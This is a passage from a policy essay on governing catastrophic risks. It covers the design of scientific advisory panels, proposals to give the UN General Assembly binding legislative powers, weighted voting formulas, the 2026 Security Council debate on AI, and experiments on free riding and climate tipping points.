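Those six support some modest advice. A committee should be large enough to represent different views but small enough for members to talk to one another. Its members should differ in speciality, background and opinion, and clear procedures should define their roles. An earlier review found that a committee's membership affects its recommendations, which is the best reason to care who chooses the members. Researchers disagree on other questions. Some think a strong leader helps, while others think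 a leader makes members less independent.

Researchers have also described two ways a committee can fail without outside pressure. Members may do little because each expects the others to do the work, or they may keep quiet about doubts that the majority does not share. A panel independent of all governments and companies could therefore still miss a danger. For catastrophic risks, the second failure is more worrying, because the first person to notice a new danger will usually be in a minority.

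The case studies also suggest limits to what good design can achieve. Interviews with 29 people about WHO's malaria programme showed that strong evidence often didn't lead to agreement if policymakers couldn't use it or didn't accept the process behind it. A comparison of six environmental agreements, including those on ozone, acid rain and whaling, concluded that science rarely drives policy. Scientists helped put problems on the agenda, but they needed allies and press coverage, and even then they usually had to wait.

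### A body that drafts laws

All these bodies can claim to leave policy choices to others. The technology office in the 2020 proposal could not claim this if it drafted legislation. For a law on the waterproof fibre that scars workers' lungs and kills seal pups, scientists could estimate how many workers would fall ill at each level of dust. But the office would also have to decide whether to exempt surgeons' gowns from a ban on hikers' jackets, how long to give factories to change over, and who should support the workers who lose their jobs. Expertise in toxicology doesn't give a person's opinion on these questions any extra weight.

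Even the assessment involves some judgement, as the votes on endosulfan showed. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. Eight months later the EU's food safety agency called it unlikely to cause cancer. The cancer agency judged the hazard from public studies, while the EU agency judged the risk at realistic exposures and also counted unpublished studies submitted by companies. Both could defend their methods, but each method made a different answer more likely, and a law's opponents would cite whichever finding suited them.

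A body's claim to neutrality will protect it less as its drafts become more influential. A government that lost out could correctly say that unelected experts had decided how to weigh its factories against seals that matter to other people. The proposal's separate Office of Ethical Assessment would help by making some of the values behind such decisions explicit, but it would comment on a draft only after the technology office had made the choices.

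### Comparing the remedies

The best remedy for this problem is to have separate units assess the science and draft the laws. A group of scientists would publish its findings before drafting began. A second group, with lawyers, economists and people from the affected countries, would then draft two or three options and state what each would cost and whom it would protect. Delegates could reject a draft without having to dispute the findings. The EU used roughly this procedure when it banned titanium dioxide in food.

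Velasco and colleagues credit a similar separation with preserving trust in the UN's radiation committee, though the committee must rely on other bodies to act on its findings. This adds a step between findings and action, which could matter for AI. Separation also cannot remove the judgements made within the assessment.

Published dissents deal with those judgements better. The AI Panel's July report represents a "broad consensus" and says that no member need endorse every point, but readers cannot tell who disagreed or about what. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety* (2024), which set the procedures for the International AI Safety Report, allows that report to note dissenting views when differences persist. This gives a lone expert a place to warn of a new danger. An expert from a producing country could also use it to manufacture doubt, so dissenters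 should have to sign their names and cite their evidence.

All 40 members of the AI Panel serve until February 2029, so one vote could replace the entire Panel and lose what its members had learned about working together. If members can seek reappointment, they also have a reason to please the governments that will vote. The International Court of Justice has a better arrangement, electing a third of its judges every three years to nine-year terms. A science panel would need shorter terms, because expertise in AI becomes outdated quickly, but it could also stagger them and bar reappointment.

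Assessed funding, the dues that every UN member must pay according to an agreed scale, would prevent any single donor from buying influence. The radiation committee has long been funded this way. The AI Panel is not, because the Assembly asked for secretariat support "within existing resources" and encouraged donations for the rest. But assessed funding is not entirely safe, because governments pay late or withhold their dues, and the American office lost public funding it had received every year. Voluntary funding can recover faster when a hostile government withdraws its money. When the United States stopped paying for the IPCC in 2017, European governments increased their contributions. A fixed sum from the regular budget, with pooled donations on top, would protect a panel better than either source alone. Tucker and colleagues also recommend pooling, so that nobody can link a government's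 gift to a particular report.

Conflict-of-interest rules are the easiest remedy to adopt and the one the AI Panel most obviously lacks. The panel could follow the European Medicines Agency, which publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, WHO, which discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports, or the IPCC, where a committee reviews declarations in confidence. Publication seems right for AI because so many experts have worked for AI companies or own shares in them.

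A panel must still decide what to do about a conflict of interest after it has been disclosed. The International Agency for Research on Cancer has a sensible rule for this. It may invite a specialist with essential knowledge and a serious conflict of interest to answer questions and explain the data, but not to take part in the evaluation. Under such a rule, the AI Panel could still hear from its members at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce about how companies build their models, while others judged whether the models were safe.

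## National sovereignty and the case for binding rules

Even a panel that everyone trusted could fail if a country with a dangerous laboratory ignored its advice, as the country would usually have the right to do under present law. The 2020 proposal would remove that right, so it is far more contentious than a plan for another panel.

### How one refusal can expose everyone

States now choose which international laws to accept, and *UN Specialized Agencies and Governance for Global Risks* compares this to letting citizens opt out of national laws. Drivers who opted out of the speed limit would save a few minutes, but everyone else on the road would share the danger. Similarly, a country that let a laboratory build mirror bacteria would keep any profits, but if the bacteria escaped, they would endanger every other country too.

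The case for binding rules is stronger for engineered viruses than for greenhouse gases. A country that refuses to cut its emissions makes the problem worse, but other countries' cuts still help. A single release of an engineered virus could be enough to cause a global catastrophe, whatever precautions other countries had taken. The economist Scott Barrett calls such cases "weakest link" problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), because everyone's safety depends on the country that does least.

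The world eradicated smallpox, which was also a weakest-link problem, without a treaty obliging governments to take part. The World Health Organization had to eliminate the virus in every country, so any government could have spoiled the campaign by staying out. Governments joined because each wanted to be rid of the disease and because donors helped the poorer ones. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

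Binding rules therefore matter most when safety depends on every country's cooperation and some government expects to gain by refusing. Advanced AI fits this description well, since a country that rejected limits might hope to overtake its rivals. Mirror bacteria fit it less well, because hardly anyone wants to make them.

### What states would give up

The main changes are in three articles of the UN Charter, which *The General Assembly* prints in both versions:

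| Article | Current Charter | 2020 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Each member has up to five representatives | Representatives "directly proportional to each member nation's voting share" |
| 10 | The Assembly "may discuss" and "may make recommendations" | The Assembly may "enact legislation" within "strictly limited authority" |
| 11 | The Assembly "may consider the general principles of cooperation" on peace, and refers action to the Security Council | The Assembly has "the primary responsibility" for peace, and members "agree to accept and carry out" its laws |

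States would lose the right to decline a rule, and small states would lose their equal vote. The five permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto. All states would lose most of their armed forces, because the Assembly could pass laws for "universal, enforceable and comprehensive national disarmament". Officials who broke these laws could face arrest by a UN civil police force, and being a head of state would be no defence. The Assembly could eventually raise certain taxes.

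A state could not avoid the disarmament plan by staying outside the UN. Under draft Article 11, the Executive Council would first ask such a state to accept the plan. If it refused, the Assembly would decide on "measures to be taken" to carry out the plan on that state's territory.

States would keep every power that the revised Charter did not transfer, and a new Article 2 would specify which powers they kept. For example, the Assembly would leave the existing agencies to supervise financial policy.

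The draft has no article on technology yet, so a government that cares mainly about pandemics or AI would have to accept disarmament first and hope that a law on dangerous technology followed.

### How the Assembly would share out its votes

China and Nauru each have one vote in the UN General Assembly. *The General Assembly* points out that the 129 members that pay least into the UN budget could form a two-thirds majority, although together they pay only 1.6 per cent of it. Large countries tolerate this because the Assembly's resolutions don't bind them. The paper accepts that countries would never agree to a world legislature unless voting power broadly matched their size.

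Their solution updates a formula by Joseph Schwartzberg, an American geographer who published it in *Transforming the United Nations System* (2013). A country's voting share, W, is the average of three percentages:

W = (P + C + M) ÷ 3

P is the country's share of world population and C is its share of the world economy. M is its share of UN membership, which is 1/193, or 0.518 per cent, for every country. Schwartzberg measured the economy by national income at market exchange rates. The formula here instead averages two measures of economic output, one at market rates and one adjusted for lower prices in poor countries. This raises C for countries like India, where the average income in 2017 was $1,976 at market rates but $7,194 after adjusting for prices.

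For the United States, the calculation is (4.350 + 19.981 + 0.518) ÷ 3 = 8.283 per cent. The table compares the United States with a large poor country and a very small one. The draft doesn't fix the number of seats in the Assembly, so the last column assumes 580, about the smallest number at which every country would earn one.

| | P (%) | C (%) | M (%) | W (%) | Seats out of 580 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
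| United States | 4.350 | 19.981 | 0.518 | 8.283 | 48 |
| India | 17.885 | 5.404 | 0.518 | 7.936 | 46 |
| Lesotho | 0.030 | 0.004 | 0.518 | 0.184 | 1 |

The United States would have 16 times its present share of the votes and India 15 times, while Lesotho would lose almost two-thirds of its share. Lesotho would still have about 14 times as many votes per person as India, and the United States would have about four times as many as India.

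China would have the largest share of votes, at 12 per cent. Russia, the United Kingdom and France would have less than 2 per cent each, so they would be giving up their Security Council vetoes for very little voting power. The five permanent members together would have about a quarter of the votes, too few to block a two-thirds majority.

The book suggests that some sensitive decisions might also need the support of two-thirds of the representatives from the 19 most populous countries. This clause could give China and the United States their veto back. By the book's figures, they would supply roughly two-fifths of those representatives, so they could together stop a law on AI if both delegations voted as blocs.

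The paper identifies other weaknesses in the formula. It rewards governments for population growth and for economic growth of any kind. It also keeps some of the present reward for countries that split up, as Czechoslovakia did in 1993, doubling its votes. The paper describes the formula as a transitional arrangement until better measures of welfare exist.

### Why the permanent members can block reform

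Two-thirds of UN members must vote for an amendment to the Charter, and two-thirds must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. This applies whether the General Assembly proposes the amendment under Article 108 or a review conference does so under Article 109. In an essay on reforming the Security Council, Sharei calls the agreement of all five the biggest challenge facing any amendment. In the United States, 34 of the 100 senators could block ratification.

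Reformers put their hopes in the review conference itself, because no permanent member can veto the decision to hold it. That decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine of the Security Council's 15 members. *Reviving Article 109*, published by WFM-IGP, a federation of groups that favour world federalism, argues that the record is more encouraging than people assume. Global Governance Forum's *Reinventing the United Nations* makes a similar case for a conference. The Assembly agreed to the idea in principle in 1955, but the UN has never held one.

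Hathaway, Mills and Zimmerman (2024) write that formally amending the UN Charter has proven nearly impossible. One of the few exceptions began in December 1963, when the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 members to 15. Of the five permanent members, only China, then represented by the government in Taiwan, voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained. All five ratified the change within two years, mainly because they did not want to offend the many newly independent states.

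So permanent members can change their minds under pressure. But the 1963 amendment left their veto intact, while the 2020 proposal would abolish it.

### A new United Nations without those who refuse

Lopez-Claros later led the drafting of a complete replacement Charter, the Global Governance Forum's *A Second United Nations Charter* (2024), which includes a way around the veto. According to Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for a world parliament, reforming states could use it if a permanent member prepared to block changes that had broad agreement at a review conference. They could found a new organisation, also called the United Nations, and claim the rights of the old one.

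The model is the United States in 1787, when the existing union could change its rules only if all 13 states agreed. The framers therefore wrote a constitution that would take effect among any nine states that ratified it. North Carolina and Rhode Island held out at first. Rhode Island joined in May 1790, soon after the Senate voted to cut off trade with it.

That worked because the last states to refuse were small and depended on their neighbours, but the states most likely to refuse now are the largest. If the United States and China stayed out, the new organisation would be without two countries that make up about 37 per cent of the world economy, by the book's own figures, and host most of the world's computing power for AI. The UN did replace the League of Nations, but the United States and the Soviet Union were among the UN's founders.

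The new organisation would also face legal problems. Its laws could not bind states that stayed out, and under the old Charter, members' obligations to it override those under other treaties. A country that belonged to both organisations could receive conflicting orders and would have to decide which one to recognise as the legitimate United Nations.

The International Criminal Court shows what a body founded without the great powers can do. The United States, China and Russia never joined, but the Court can still try their citizens for crimes committed in member states. In March 2023 its judges issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children, but Russia did not hand him over.

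If one country's refusal can expose everyone to a catastrophe, the fallback of an organisation without the countries most likely to refuse does not remove the danger. This undermines the argument for the whole plan. The organisation could still coordinate trade restrictions, or set standards that companies follow to sell to its members, but a group of states could do both without claiming to be the UN.

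### Whether states can consent in advance

Many international lawyers would object in principle as well as on practical grounds. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the League's world court held that the rules binding states "emanate from their own free will". Requiring consent protects weak states in particular. Many UN members were colonies within living memory, and they have reason to distrust distant authorities that claim to know what is good for them. Countries also disagree deeply about religion, property and the proper limits of government, and there is no world community whose members have agreed to accept being outvoted.

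The 2020 proposal replies that a state would consent once, by joining, and then follow the procedure it had accepted. States already do this when they accept the Security Council's authority, or when they join a drug treaty whose commission can add substances by vote. This answers the objection well if the state knows what it is joining. That is why the proposal lists the Assembly's powers and borrows the European Union's principle of subsidiarity, which holds that decisions belong at the lowest level that can handle them. Under this principle, pollution in a river that stays inside one country would be left to that country, but an organism that could spread across the world would not.

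Two parts of the plan weaken this reply. It is unclear whether each country would have to agree whenever the Assembly's powers grew. And an amendment to the present Charter binds every member once two-thirds have ratified it, so up to 64 countries could come under a world legislature they had not accepted. At the UN's founding conference, governments recorded an understanding that a state in that position could leave, but under the new Article 11 it would still be bound by the disarmament plan after leaving.

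The European Union is more careful about consent, gaining new powers only when every member ratifies a new treaty. An Assembly that needed the same approval before it could legislate on AI would be much slower, but its laws would be more legitimate.

### Who the legislators would answer to

The American political scientist Robert Dahl (not the Arthur Dahl of the 2020 proposal) argued in 1999 that international organisations could not be democratic. Citizens have little control over foreign policy even in well-run democracies, because the subject is remote and they know little about it. A world legislature would be more remote still. In an Assembly of 580, the average member would represent about 14 million people, and each Indian member more than 30 million. A member of the European Parliament represents about 600,000, and many Europeans would struggle to name theirs.

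The proposed answer is to introduce elections gradually. For the first eight years, national legislatures would choose most of the representatives. Voters would choose at least half of them for the next two four-year terms, and all of them after that. Nobody could serve more than three terms. International monitors would have to certify each election.

The Assembly would therefore not be fully elected for at least 16 years, and it could postpone the change. Certifying elections creates a worse problem. If monitors rejected an election in China, 12 per cent of the seats could be empty while the Assembly's laws still bound China's 1.4 billion people. If they accepted a rigged election to avoid this, they would weaken the claim that the Assembly represents voters.

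A citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lottery, would avoid some of these difficulties. In 2021 a privately organised Global Assembly brought together 100 people chosen this way to discuss climate change online, and presented their conclusions at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. Members of such an assembly don't answer to a party or have to fund a campaign. But nobody can vote them out, so an assembly is better suited to advising legislators than to replacing them.

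### Whether powerful states would stay

The League of Nations failed partly because powerful states could stay out or leave. The United States never joined, Japan and Germany gave notice of withdrawal in 1933, and Italy did the same in 1937. States have also left bodies with much weaker powers than the proposed legislature would have, and any state that left the legislature would take its laboratories and data centres outside the law. A strict system that lacks important states might protect the world less than a mild one that includes every state.

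Supporters of binding rules can point to the European Union, whose members accept laws they voted against. Most EU laws can pass with the support of 55 per cent of member governments, if they represent 65 per cent of the population. The Union has hardly any police of its own and relies mostly on national courts to enforce its laws. When Poland refused to pay a daily fine over its judicial reforms, the European Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funding. The United Kingdom, which left in 2020, is the only member state to have left.

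But the EU began in the 1950s with six neighbouring countries cooperating on coal and steel. When majority voting was about to expand in 1965, France boycotted meetings for about half a year, and the six then agreed in practice to keep negotiating whenever a country said its vital interests were at stake. Majority voting became routine only in the late 1980s. Governments accepted it largely because they wanted a single market, and a member that leaves loses some of its access to that market. The proposed Assembly would have nothing comparable to offer, except possibly security.

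*Bridging the governance gap*, the concluding chapter of the 2020 book, acknowledges the comparison's other weakness. It notes that sceptics see the great advances in cooperation as responses to the two world wars, and that the EU brought together the countries that had fought them. This precedent is discouraging for a plan meant to prevent catastrophes, because it suggests that global institutions may have to wait for a comparable shock.

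### A world authority in the wrong hands

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that a world authority could itself become a global catastrophe. He observed that totalitarian governments have usually ended because they lost a war or lost faith in themselves, often after a leader died and the successors saw how much better other countries were doing. A totalitarian world government might last indefinitely because it would have no foreign enemies and no better-off neighbours. Caplan guessed that such a government had a 5 per cent chance of arising in the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more.

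The number is only a guess, but the mechanism is plausible. The 2020 proposal would create some of the conditions for it, since national armies would shrink while a world force grew. A faction that controlled both the Executive Council and that force would have few armed opponents.

The proposed safeguards are a defined list of powers, term limits, appeals to the International Court of Justice and regular reviews. These would help against ordinary abuses, but written limits have often failed in countries where the people with the weapons stopped respecting them. Leaving most armed force with national governments would be more reliable. The world authority would then be much less dangerous if somebody captured it, but it would also be unable to compel a great power.

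This objection has little force against a narrower body. A commission that could ban a chemical or require safety tests for AI models, with national governments enforcing its decisions, would be hard to use for tyranny. At worst, it would probably stop something useful or favour one country's companies.

### The Security Council debate of September 2026

The Security Council's discussion of AI on 23 September 2026 gave governments an opportunity to say how much authority they would accept. France called the meeting, which was the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Interest was high that week, with AI mentioned in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate, up from five speeches four years earlier.

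The companies asked for rules. According to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI said that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also called for ways to verify commitments, common safety tests and a system for alerting other countries to serious incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

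The United States refused. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" AI's development. This was already American policy. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that a senior State Department official had rejected a global framework in June and urged governments to see AI "through the lens of opportunity".

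Russia wanted governments to keep control of any talks, though it did not object to holding them. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said that states should decide at national level how humans supervise AI, and that any dialogue should be between governments and by consensus. RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), a Russian news agency's account of the speech, also reports his complaint that Western countries dominate the Security Council and might use it to impose their own interests. The complaint about representation is reasonable, although Russia can veto any binding Council decision.

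China and France both favoured governing AI through the UN. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel, with a stronger voice for developing countries, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). But he called for a framework based on broad consensus and insisted that each country may choose its own AI technology. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, went further, urging states to write common rules within the UN and create a global mechanism for governing AI (尚 and 谭, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026). The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, hoped to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a single set of global standards.

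None of the five proposed letting a majority bind the rest. The American and Russian positions are incompatible with a world legislature, and either country could block the Charter amendment. The Chinese position is more favorable to the UN, but it is not clear that China would accept being outvoted there.

Later statements did not narrow these differences. In November a General Assembly committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. According to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), the text excludes military uses and calls for the protection of human rights throughout an AI system's life, and the full Assembly will consider it in December. Dmitry Chumakov, another Russian deputy ambassador, said its supporters wanted a digital future not dictated by certain countries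 and corporations. *Нейросети не должны быть привилегией избранных. Россия и США поспорили в ООН* (Antipov, 2026) describes the resolution as an initiative to reduce technological dependence.

Some of the 57 may have been voting against Russia more than against the text. Still, only two states had opposed the appointment of the UN AI Panel in February, which suggests that governments can agree much more easily on who should study AI than on how to govern it.

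On 24 November, five weeks before leaving office, Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Security Council to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also repeated his call for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. "Killer robots must have no place in our future," he told the ambassadors, as quoted in Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

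### Agreements among a few states

When a few governments control a danger, they can limit it without a world legislature or even a treaty open to everyone. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom took ten days in Moscow to agree on a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Other countries could then join. France and China refused, and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Radioactive fallout still dropped sharply, because the three founders had carried out nearly all the earlier tests.

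The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-destroying gases, shows how a small group of countries can grow. It needed only 11 ratifications to take effect, provided those countries accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the gases. Its members then stopped buying the gases from countries outside the treaty, so staying out meant losing customers. Eventually every member of the UN joined.

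Governments are already forming smaller groups on AI. The Center on International Cooperation describes coalitions of like-minded states and a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, alongside the UN's efforts. The United States promotes partnerships among free-market economies through a series of meetings called Pax Silica. China has launched a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which it calls the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. These two groups could easily become rival blocs with different safety standards.

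The deal between the United States and China could be more useful because it includes the two countries that matter most. They could agree to report dangerous failures or to test whether their strongest AI models could help someone make biological weapons, and neither would be bound by other countries' votes. But other countries would bear the risks without a say in the rules, and either party could withdraw, as the United States did in 2019 from its treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles.

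Such an agreement would also have to cover models published for anyone to download, as many Chinese companies' models are. A third country can run a published model without the large data centres needed to train it, and nobody can recall the copies. The test ban could still work when two countries refused to join, because each explosion added only a little to the fallout. But a single published copy of an AI model that could help someone make a pandemic virus might be enough to defeat the purpose of an AI agreement.

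## Why governments fail to act and what a science body could change

Even an agreement between two countries needs governments that want to act, and the 2020 proposal relies on better scientific advice to motivate them. Dahl writes that a global consultative process, based on evidence and the common interest, would change the "current dynamic of large-scale inertia". He attributes that inertia partly to politicians' lack of scientific training and to scientific reports that are often hard to obtain and read. But he also writes that even politicians who have the evidence usually put political, economic and ideological interests ahead of it. Clearer reports would therefore help much more when ministers don't understand the science than when they understand it but have other priorities.

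### Five reasons for doing nothing

Ignorance is the easiest cause of inaction to remove. Before 1974, governments could not have restricted CFCs to protect the ozone layer, because nobody knew that the gases destroyed ozone. Once scientists find a danger, a good advisory body can tell every government about it within weeks.

Doubt is harder to address. A government may hear a warning but not believe it, perhaps because the scientists come from a rival country. An assessment by experts from every region can greatly reduce this kind of doubt. But some doubt is created deliberately. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". A company that profits from doubt can fund new objections whenever scientists answer the old ones.

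Short terms of office give politicians a reason to delay prevention even when they believe the evidence, because the costs come now and the benefits may come after they leave office. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, although a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Better advice to politicians would do little to change this, because voters would still overlook prevention.

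Lobbying works because the people who would lose from a new rule usually know who they are. A factory owner can calculate what a ban would cost, while the people it would save from cancer in thirty years don't know it affects them. Publicizing the evidence can embarrass a government that sides with the factory, but the factory keeps its profits and political allies. Some rules address the lobbying itself. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, for example, requires governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's interests. Participants in *Complex Interventions for a Complex System?*, a study of how industries influence health policy, wanted similar clauses in treaties on other unhealthy products.

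The fifth cause is free riding, which means relying on other countries' efforts without contributing. It is the only cause that can stop a well-informed, honest government that plans for the long term from acting.

### Free riding in numbers

Suppose ten similar countries face a shared danger. Each can pay $10 billion to reduce it, and each payment brings $2 billion in benefits to every country, including the one that pays. The table shows the net result for one country, in billions of dollars.

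| | The other nine pay | The other nine do not pay |
|---|---|---|
| This country pays | 20 − 10 = 10 | 2 − 10 = −8 |
| This country does not pay | 18 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, the country is $8 billion better off if it doesn't pay. If all ten governments follow this reasoning, none of them gains anything, although each would have gained $10 billion if they had all paid. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

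Now suppose a science body discovers that the danger is twice as bad, so that each payment is worth $4 billion to every country. If all ten paid, each would gain $30 billion, three times as much as before. But a country that refused would still save $10 billion and lose only $4 billion in benefits, so refusing would remain the better choice. A government would pay regardless of what the others did only if its own benefit from the payment exceeded the cost, which may happen when the country is very large or the remedy is very cheap.

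The result changes if there is a danger point. Suppose that every country will lose $50 billion unless all ten pay $10 billion each. Once the other nine have paid, the last country can avoid a $50 billion loss for $10 billion, so it is better off paying. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces" the agreement. This is a coordination problem, in which no country gains by cheating once the others have paid. But the countries still need to trust one another, because a government that expects another to refuse will keep its money.

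This may give a science body a way to overcome free riding. If it could tell governments exactly where a danger point lay, their own interests might lead them to act.

### Experiments with a danger point

Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, another economist, tested the idea by having students play for real money. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they reported that fear of a known danger point made cooperation almost certain, even when players were unsure how large the loss would be. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the danger point was.

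The next experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), measured how much uncertainty groups could tolerate. In Magdeburg, Germany, 500 students played a game in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions, and another €20 that they could not spend on chips. A student's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15.

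In the simplest version, the group needed 150 chips. Each student went home with €32.50 if everyone bought 15 chips, and with €16 if nobody bought any. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but they could break their pledges. In the other versions, they knew only a range for the danger point, and a computer picked the exact number afterwards.

| Chips needed to avoid the loss | Groups that avoided it, out of ten | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
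|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 for certain, and 6 with a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 for certain, and 1 with a 7% chance | 18% |

The theory predicts the sudden drop between the second and third rows. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns 5 cents to the buyer, so its net cost is 95 cents. When the range is ten chips wide, one more chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by a tenth, which is worth €1.50 on average, so the chip is worth buying. With a range of twenty chips, the reduction is only a twentieth, worth 75 cents, which is less than the chip's net cost. The break-even width is 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

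This is discouraging for a body whose task is to reduce uncertainty. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 would be a major scientific achievement, but it saved nobody in the game. Only narrowing it further, from 20 chips to ten, made much difference. Barrett told Climate Central that uncertainty about the climate's danger point would have to fall to nearly zero, which he said was impossible.

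A later experiment was a little more encouraging. In the 2014 game, the students made one decision with fixed information, but governments decide repeatedly and learn as they go. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) therefore had 240 people in Australia play ten rounds in groups of six. Each player began with $40 and could contribute up to $4 a round. A group that contributed too little lost 90 per cent of its members' remaining money.

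Some groups knew from the start that they needed $120. The others knew only that the figure lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range to either $84–156 or $108–132. The average chance of avoiding the loss was 90 per cent for groups that knew the danger point and 42 per cent for those that knew only the original range throughout. The wide warning didn't help (38 per cent), but the narrow one raised the chance to 61 per cent, and contributions rose significantly in the second half of the game. With only ten groups for each version, the improvement from 42 to 61 per cent could have been luck.

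So uncertainty did much less damage when people played repeatedly. But most groups given the narrow warning aimed for the middle of the range, which took $20 from each player and left an even chance of disaster. Contributing $22 each would have made them completely safe, but only two groups in ten reached that amount. A science body that gives governments a range should probably expect them to aim for the middle, and should state plainly how much risk remains there.

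Unlike these players, real governments are unequal in wealth and in exposure to harm, have voters and lobbyists, and don't all believe the same scientists. Hurlstone and colleagues also caution that the games cannot show how precisely scientists would have to locate a real tipping point. The players at least knew the odds, which nobody does for a new technology. Other similar experiments found that not knowing the odds hurt cooperation most, though groups coped better when members signalled early that they would pay a fair share.

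The games are also a better model of dangers that build up towards a limit, such as emissions, than of weakest-link dangers, such as an engineered microbe. With a microbe, governments know that every country must refrain from making it, but they doubt whether it is dangerous at all. None of these experiments tested that kind of doubt, since the players always knew that a loss was possible. Scientific evidence might well persuade governments more easily about microbes than about climate change, and it has already done much to persuade them about mirror bacteria.

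### Watching other governments

A science body could also reduce free riding by reporting on what governments do as well as on the risks themselves. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, describes a widely held theory that international institutions help states escape the prisoners' dilemma by supplying information, including whether other states comply. In the example of the ten countries, a government that can see who pays can threaten to stop paying if others stop, a threat that wouldn't be credible without that information.

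Scientists can sometimes trace pollution to a country without needing its permission. The best example is CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer and that countries should have stopped making by 2010. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of the gas had been rising since about 2012. The next year another team used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities inspected factories, and emissions soon fell again.

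Governments are less reliable when they report on their own conduct. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* notes that critics routinely question countries' annual self-assessments under WHO's health regulations, partly because governments can manipulate them. Many global environmental treaties require members to evaluate how well the treaty is working, and Selin and Selin (2026) observe that these evaluations depend heavily on scientific and technical information. Secret biological research will be much harder to measure independently, since it may leave no trace in the air.

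### Why ozone went better than climate

Scientists warned of ozone loss and global warming at about the same time. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after Molina and Rowland's 1974 paper on CFCs. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Governments signed the climate convention 13 years later. Countries have since cut their production and use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by about 99 per cent, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are about 60 per cent higher than in 1990.

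Better evidence does not explain the difference. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica but had not yet firmly established that CFCs caused it.

Cost explains more. In the 1980s the US government estimated that complying with the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits over more than a century, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had acted alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion, far more than its costs, so it had no reason to free ride. For the Kyoto Protocol on climate, the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that the United States would pay $325 billion for $12 billion in benefits. More recent estimates of climate damage are much higher, but American politicians saw figures like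 these when they rejected the treaty.

CFCs were cheap to give up because companies could replace them and only a few companies made them. DuPont, which produced about a quarter of the world's supply, supported international limits in 1986, expecting to sell the substitutes. Fossil fuels, by contrast, provide about four-fifths of the world's energy, and some countries' economies depend on selling them.

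Barrett and Dannenberg give more weight to the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty. They argue that governments must create such a penalty themselves when the point at which danger begins is too uncertain to scare countries into acting. The argument is plausible but difficult to test, because the threat of trade restrictions worked so well that members rarely had to carry it out.

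Another approach is to classify problems by how far governments' interests conflict. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* reports that some scholars call ozone a "benign" problem for the European Community, meaning that the interests involved were largely in harmony. This seems to understate the conflict at the time, which is easy to do now that the problem has been solved. European chemical companies exported CFCs, and the Community resisted deep cuts for most of the negotiations.

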